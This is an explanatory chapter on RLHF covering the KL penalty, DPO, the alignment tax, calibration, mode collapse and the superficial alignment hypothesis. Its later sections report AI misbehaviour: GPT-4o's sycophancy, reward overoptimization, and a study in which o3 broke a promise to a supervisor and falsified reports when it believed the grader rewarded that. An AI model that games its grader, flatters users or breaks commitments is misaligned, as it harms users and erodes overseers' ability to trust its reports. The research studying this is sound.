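The KL penalty looks like a safety device bolted on to the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it changes the nature of the problem, and they do so by working out what the model would be if training succeeded completely. Take one prompt and leave out the pre-training term. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of reply y. The objective is then:

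J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Dividing by −β turns the search for the largest value into a search for the smallest value of:

Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − r(y)/β ] = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the numbers π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, fixes that:

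π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z. The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Bayesian statisticians update beliefs in this way. They start with a prior probability for each possibility, multiply it by a measure of how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescale the results. In RLHF, the prior is the starting model, and the evidence is that the reply should be good. The fourteen example conversations in the previous section made the same kind of update for a single conversation, while RLHF makes it in the model's weights.

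The question about the capital of France can serve as an example. Suppose that the 30% chance of an answer consists of 25% for the bare answer and 5% for an answer with an explanation, and that the reward model gives scores of −2, 1 and 2. (A real run would start from the SFT model, which would already answer more often.)

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Result with β = 1 | Result with β = 0.5 |
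|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More quiz questions | 0.70 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Bare answer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Answer with explanation | 0.05 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

With β = 1, the chance that the model gives either kind of answer rises from 30% to 92%. The bare answer is still the most likely reply, despite its lower reward, because it started out five times as likely as the explanation. Halving β doubles the weight of the reward, which makes the explanation more likely than the bare answer.

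Filtering the starting model's replies would produce the same probabilities without any training. Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 replies, and we keep all of the explanations, 37% of the bare answers and 2% of the quiz questions, the proportions given by exp(reward). About 50 explanations, 92 bare answers and 13 lists of quiz questions remain, and their shares match the column for β = 1. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering and RLHF as two ways of approximating the same target. Filtering throws away 845 of 1,000 replies every time someone asks a question, whereas RLHF needs the extra computation only once, during training.

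The best policy under this objective is a compromise between a high reward and a low penalty. With β = 1, leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of −1.05 and no penalty. Always giving the explanation gets the highest possible reward, 2, but the penalty is 3.00, so the total is −1.00, which is hardly any better. The mixture in the table has an average reward of 1.07 and a penalty of 0.94, for a total of 0.13, the highest of the three.

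β sets how strongly the ideal policy responds to the labellers' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means that labellers prefer one reply to the other by odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73 to 27. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds by these odds. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by the square of these odds, and with OpenAI's β of 0.02 by the fiftieth power. Even a gap of 0.1, where labellers would be split 52 to 48, should then make the favoured reply about 150 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. The ideal policy for InstructGPT would therefore have written almost nothing except its highest-scoring replies. A run with about eight attempts per prompt is unlikely to have come close to that policy, so the short training probably restrained the model in addition to the penalty.

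If a reply starts with a probability of zero, no reward can raise it, because training multiplies the starting probability. Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, but a reply that the model never writes in practice can't earn a reward either, which limits what this kind of training can do.

It is less certain how well the Bayesian reading fits real models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, along with prompting, as a way of conditioning a predictor, but they are unsure whether a model trained with RLHF is still best understood as a predictor. The formula can't be used to settle this, because it gives only the probabilities that perfect training would produce, and two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways.

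Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula partly explains this. If the rewards of the starting model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ideal policy has an average reward s²/β higher than the starting model, at a divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain is then exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence. However, real training may not pass through these ideal policies.

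### A few good replies, or all the likely ones

Both phases can be written as minimising a KL divergence, but with the model in opposite positions. Pre-training minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution of text and Q is the model. SFT does the same with the labellers' replies as P. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), where π is the model and π* is its target. A KL divergence is an average over samples from the first distribution, so the order matters a lot when the model can't match its target exactly.

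Suppose the target distribution assigns a probability of 49.5% to each of two good replies and 1% to a bad one. A narrow model produces only one of the good replies, while a broad model produces all three equally often.

| Model | Good reply A | Good reply B | Bad reply | Divergence with the target first | Divergence with the model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
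| Broad | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The broad model does better when the target comes first, as in pre-training. Half of the samples are then reply B, and each one adds a large loss for the narrow model, which gives that reply almost no probability. The narrow model does better when the model comes first, as in reinforcement learning. It is penalized little for missing reply B because it hardly ever writes it, while the broad model writes the bad reply a third of the time and is penalized each time.

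Researchers call the two tendencies "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking". Mass-covering suits text prediction, because a predictor has to be ready for anything that people write. Mode-seeking suits an assistant, which needs to give only one reply at a time and does the user no harm by leaving out other good ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A language model should know about it, but an assistant shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

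However, the order of the two distributions is not the main reason RLHF narrows a model's output. In the France example, the ideal policy matched its target exactly and still dropped most of the quiz questions, because the reward had already removed them from the target. The comparison of narrow and broad models above concerns what happens when training falls short of the target. Lambert also cautions against reasoning too freely from mode-seeking, because it is usually illustrated with a single-peaked model, and language models have many peaks.

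### Without the penalty

If β is zero, the objective does not reward variety. The best policy gives all of its probability to the highest-scoring reply, so in the France example it would write the explanation every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward model scored every reply perfectly, because the objective would still penalise the policy for ever writing the second-best one. They cite work on translation, summarising, storytelling and dialogue in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

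Korbak and colleagues argue that this matters even when someone wants only one translation of a sentence, because a model's spread of probabilities also indicates its uncertainty, and its single most likely output is often not very good. They accept, though, that there is a case for caring only about the best output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty also helps keep the policy close to the SFT model's replies. The reward model was trained on those replies, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

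Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about training language models. They argue that models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without the penalty, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They therefore attribute the success of the training to minimising the divergence.

The first half of that argument now looks weaker. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, were trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and the Kimi recipe does not even include a copy of the starting model for comparison. Lambert and his colleagues measured the trade-off while training a model to work at a computer's command line. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

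These developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which are harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model's scores. They also limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current batch of replies. Lambert notes that a policy that learns from its own replies tends to stay fairly close to its starting point anyway. So the Bayesian formula still describes the aim of classic RLHF well, with its human preferences and penalty, but it does not cover all reinforcement learning on language models.

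### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the ideal policy to skip the reinforcement learning. Solved for the reward, the formula reads r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). A policy and its starting model therefore imply a reward for every reply, apart from the term with Z, which nobody can easily calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

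L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) )

Gradient descent on this loss makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. With β = 1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one implies that labellers would choose the first 80% of the time. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions. But the two methods share a target only in theory, when the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough comparisons. In practice DPO usually learns from a fixed set of replies, often written by an earlier model, so it misses the chance to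 correct mistakes that the policy makes as it changes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still beats such simpler methods, though it needs far more engineering.

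## What does the second phase improve, and what does it make worse?

The early experiments on RLHF measured progress by showing people two outputs and asking which was better. This is a fair test of an assistant, but RLHF trains a model to do well on almost exactly this test, so some gain was to be expected. Results on other tests were more mixed.

### What people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They scored each model by how often labellers preferred its summary to the writer's own. Labellers preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the writers' summaries.

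Some of the gain came from length. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for these summaries over the ones posters wrote themselves fell by about five percentage points, and the 6.7-billion-weight model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained to imitate the posters' summaries. Labellers also gave the feedback-trained model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries. The posters' summaries were a modest standard, since people presumably write them in a hurry.

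InstructGPT extended the comparison to the tasks customers asked for. Labellers ranked the model after reinforcement learning highest, followed by the model after SFT, GPT-3 with a prompt full of good examples, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, even though two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts and the team had used the one with the highest reward-model score.

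Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model can't have stored more facts, but it responded to requests, while GPT-3 often continued the prompt in some other way. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of writing, which depends much more on following the request than on recalling rare facts. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

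The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Both collections consist largely of questions that a program can mark, and tasks of this kind made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, labellers found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The team also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception. With a standard prompt, an automatic judge rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. So nearly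 all of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

For toxicity, the researchers gave the models the start of a sentence, sometimes with an instruction in front, and had a program score the continuation from 0 to 1. The scores for the largest models were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
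| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.40 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to avoid toxicity, and it was more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text, because it had learned to follow instructions. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions of the same sort, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice on stealing. During training, the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues expected that the same method could teach a model to refuse if labellers preferred refusals, but they left that to later work.

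In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT scored as no less biased than GPT-3, and as more biased when told to be respectful. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and counted a model as unbiased if it gave both sentences the same probability. This measure is crude, because a model that is more confident in general scores as more biased, and the researchers suspected this had happened.

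### The alignment tax

The first version of the training made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and worried that developers would avoid alignment methods with a high one. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a paragraph.

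| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column is InstructGPT as OpenAI released it. Mixing web text into the training recovered most of the lost performance without lowering labellers' ratings, but it doubled the training time. It recovered less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained without web text scored 13.1, and InstructGPT scored only 15.2.

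The team also tried a seemingly simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-weight model, a stronger KL penalty to hold it closer to where it started. Even with penalties up to 100 times the usual strength, the two reading scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty compares the model with its starting point only on replies to customers' prompts, more than 96% of which were in English. A model can stay close to its starting point on those replies while its French gets worse. Web text covers a much wider range of language, but even with it the improvement could fade. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its reading scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

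By 2023 the alignment tax had apparently disappeared from one prominent set of tests. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of various school and professional exams before and after RLHF, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. But an average can hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and multiple-choice questions don't test writing. OpenAI published nothing about the training method, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 needed the same repair as InstructGPT.

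### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. Pre-training encourages this, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Among other evidence, it cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which RLHF left exam scores about the same but made the model's probabilities a poorer guide to which answers were right.

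The formula for the ideal policy suggests why. With InstructGPT's settings, as the previous section showed, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two replies by about 150. If a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, matching how often each is right, a gap of 0.1 in favour of the first raises its probability to 99.7%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Real training moves the model towards the ideal policy but stops well short of it.

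Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of poor calibration, though. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration at each stage of training and found that instruction tuning harmed it significantly, while RLHF afterwards harmed it little further, even over three passes. Artificial training data harmed calibration more than other kinds did. The instruction tuning result fits the earlier guess that InstructGPT became overconfident during SFT.

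The conversational format contributes too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. It also describes a cause outside the model, which is that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so developers who train for high scores also train for confident guessing. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

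One remedy is therefore to change how tests are marked, and others change the model itself. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measures poor calibration in four open models after RLHF or DPO and proposes a further round of fine-tuning that takes calibration into account. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-by-token confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. This method may work only for questions with definite answers, because confidence-based rewards show a "triviality bias" in open-ended writing.

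### Variety

An assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Researchers call this mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) recounts an early and influential measurement that Robert Kirk and colleagues first reported in 2023. Kirk's team found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both when the model summarised one post repeatedly and when it summarised different posts. They found no meaningful difference when the model followed general instructions.

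In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through the stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They took 16 replies to each prompt, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning, using a program that represents meaning as numbers. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The developers made a third version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

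| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of variety came from SFT, which trained it to imitate 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained variety when it trained on text from more sources, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the method. But the two models that Think imitated had also been through post-training, and Think may have inherited their narrowness. None of these stages is classic RLHF, since the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

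The 93% for reinforcement learning alone is less impressive than it looks. On creative writing, those models kept all of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They had not been rewarded for stories and had hardly changed. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Their wording became more varied even as their stories became more alike, so a count of repeated phrases would not have shown the loss.

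Some of the lost variety was also worthless, since a model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers to sums. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of useful variety by looking only at correct answers. 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore variety, and it made the answers worse on most tasks.

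Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the labellers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If labellers do too, a reply earns a bonus for being typical, and a base model's probabilities are a handy measure of typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

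π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so it drops out, and the policy raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. If the base model produces three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α equals β, the power is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the first joke's share rises to 97%. Even a perfectly accurate model of the labellers' preferences would not prevent this, because the preferences contain the bias.

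*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical reply tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much of mode collapse the bias explains. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so the estimated α can't be used directly in the formula. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity, which might make one both more typical and more helpful.

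Their remedy is to ask the model for five jokes, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, so the narrowed model could still produce other jokes. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about the same as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for all the answers the model could think of.

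Further training can also restore variety if developers know what the right amount is. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same survey question match. For three of four instruction-tuned models, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as they did among real respondents. After enough SFT on real answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and SFT reduced their variety. But this method requires a large sample of what people say, and no such sample exists for most requests to an assistant.

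Variety also matters to developers because reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and if all the attempts are alike, there is little to learn from. Before reinforcement learning began, *PRISM* (2026) trained a model to produce different kinds of solution on demand, which kept its attempts at mathematics and code more varied during training.

### A case of punctuation

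Many readers take frequent em dashes as a sign of machine writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by twelve models from five companies. Nearly every model wrote ten essays with no restrictions and ten under an instruction to use plain prose, about 240,000 words in total. Without restrictions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.

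Freeburg argues that base models pick up a slight habit of using dashes from the formatting of web text, and that RLHF then amplified it at OpenAI and removed it at Meta. Post-training is a plausible cause, because finished models differ widely even though companies train on similar text. But the only direct comparison of a model before and after post-training is of Llama 3.1 8B, which used four dashes in 8,186 words before and none in 9,241 words after. If the rate had not changed, all four dashes would fall in the first sample about one time in twenty. OpenAI's base models are not public, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison, and the increase there is an inference.

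Developers can easily change how often a model uses em dashes. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used 1.4 per thousand words. Users have less control. When explicitly told not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per thousand words.

### Pleasing the judge

The second phase causes more serious faults when it rewards replies that look good to a judge but are worse for the user. InstructGPT's hedging was an early case. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise, attributed several theories to "some experts" and concluded that there was no hard evidence for any of them. A labeller rewarding caution might rate that reply highly. Ouyang and colleagues thought that training on prompts written to expose such faults would greatly reduce them.

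Labellers also tend to mistake length for helpfulness and fluency for accuracy, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It recommends comparing replies of similar length, checking facts, and using experts as labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained on preferences overvalue five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It proposes adding one of these features to an existing reply, then including both versions in the reward model's training data with the altered one marked as worse.

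The best-known failure was excessive flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised them extravagantly and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic tests and a trial with some users had gone well. A few expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. Better-chosen labellers would not have been enough to prevent this failure, because the ratings came from users themselves, and people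 can sincerely like a reply that is bad for them.

Even with sound human judgements, a reward model is only an approximation of them, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find its errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People are too expensive to consult at every step, so a large reward model played the part of the human and labelled comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned. The policy trained on a small model's scores, while the researchers watched what the large one thought. The small model's scores kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score was close to:

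R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, the true score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7, and is back to zero when the divergence reaches 55.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The KL penalty did not raise the true score that a policy could reach at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping early. It is still useful when nobody knows when to stop. In Ouyang's tests, real labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained with no penalty and to those trained with 100 times the usual penalty. The other standard remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of reply the policy now writes.

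### Working for the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without having an internal representation of it. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what they intend, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

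Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the model to predict them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these roles were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

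Researchers tested copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its training. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it thought honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

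The team also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and tested cases in which the grader's preferences conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the others.

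This study examined reinforcement learning in general. The training run was meant to increase ability, used automatic graders for much of the work and included no safety training, so the results provide little direct evidence about the released o3 or classic RLHF. But the incentive is the same wherever a score decides what a model learns. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader's preference. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the version trained to cheat and 2 in the original.

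Adding examples in which the wrong lesson leads to a bad score, the usual way to correct a model that has learned it, may fail here because a model that predicts its grader correctly also scores well on the new examples. Højmark and colleagues mention a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the behaviour the grader happens to reward is acceptable. The model then no longer learns to go against instructions when it cheats, though the cheating can still carry over to other situations in unwanted ways.

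## Does the second phase add abilities, or bring out those that pre-training gave?

OpenAI explained InstructGPT by saying that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a testable claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their term for SFT and RLHF together, teaches the model which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

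### A thousand examples

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 prompts with replies, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in the even tone of an assistant, including 13 replies that refused some or all of a harmful request.

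Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves and found half of them excellent and six unacceptable.

When the team trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many answers from Stack Exchange, ChatGPT rated its replies no more helpful, but better answers and more varied questions did raise the ratings. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network how conversation works, so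 most of that skill must have come from pre-training.

The experiment provides much less evidence about RLHF, because LIMA was trained without it. DaVinci003 was trained with RLHF but started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LLaMA. Readers also chose between replies to requests for advice, recipes, comic sketches and the like, where fluency and the right format do much to make a reply preferable.

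LIMA was weakest on conduct, which, under the hypothesis, comes from the second phase. Thirteen training examples had taught it to refuse some requests, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it tended to miss bad intentions that the user only implied. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to give guidelines for using it.

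### Comparing models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined what tuning changes. Their main example was Meta's Llama 2 chat, which was trained with RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At every step, the researchers gave the base model the same question and the reply so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

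In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model also ranked the breed's name and most of the facts about its size first. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly ones that shaped the manner of the reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and apologies, such as "cannot" and "sorry". These lower-ranked tokens were most frequent near the start of a reply.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. In a 200-token reply, the base model would have ranked a different token first in about 45 places, and in about 16 of these the chat model's choice was not even in the base model's top three. The base model also never had to begin a reply or continue from its own tokens, because it always continued the chat model's text. A single different word near the beginning, such as "cannot", can determine the rest of a reply. The overlap is good evidence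 that the base model had the facts, but it only weakly supports the claim that tuning changed little.

The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt described a helpful assistant and gave three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with numbered points and a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average grades.

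| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model, three styled examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

Prompting had worked much less well with GPT-3. Stronger base models explain part of the difference, and the style of the examples explains a good deal of it. With ordinary examples in place of the styled ones, the smaller Llama scored only 3.18. The judges were OpenAI models, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, although they agreed with human judges on 88% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need tuning.

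A stricter test supports the same conclusion. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a base model gains when researchers adjust its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. This adjustment was enough to make replies safe and free of toxic language, but it left a clear gap on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions.

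### Enlarging one phase at a time

If knowledge comes from pre-training and manners from the second phase, a larger model in only one phase should improve only one of the two. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to test this without training anything. They combined the probabilities that three existing models gave to each possible next token:

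combined probability ∝ large base model × (small tuned model / small base model)

The fraction measures what fine-tuning changed in the small model. It is the same ratio that DPO treats as a reward, applied here one token at a time. Suppose that a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and that the models give these probabilities (the question comes from the paper, but the figures are invented):

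| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1955" | 60% | 2% | 0.03 | 60% | 2% |
| "Paris" | 20% | 49% | 2.45 | 36% | 88% |
| "Boston" | 20% | 49% | 2.45 | 4% | 10% |

The small tuned model responds with a place, as the user wanted, but its choice of place is little better than a guess. The large base model gives much more weight to Paris than to Boston, but even more to the year. Combining the two models produces a place, usually the right one.

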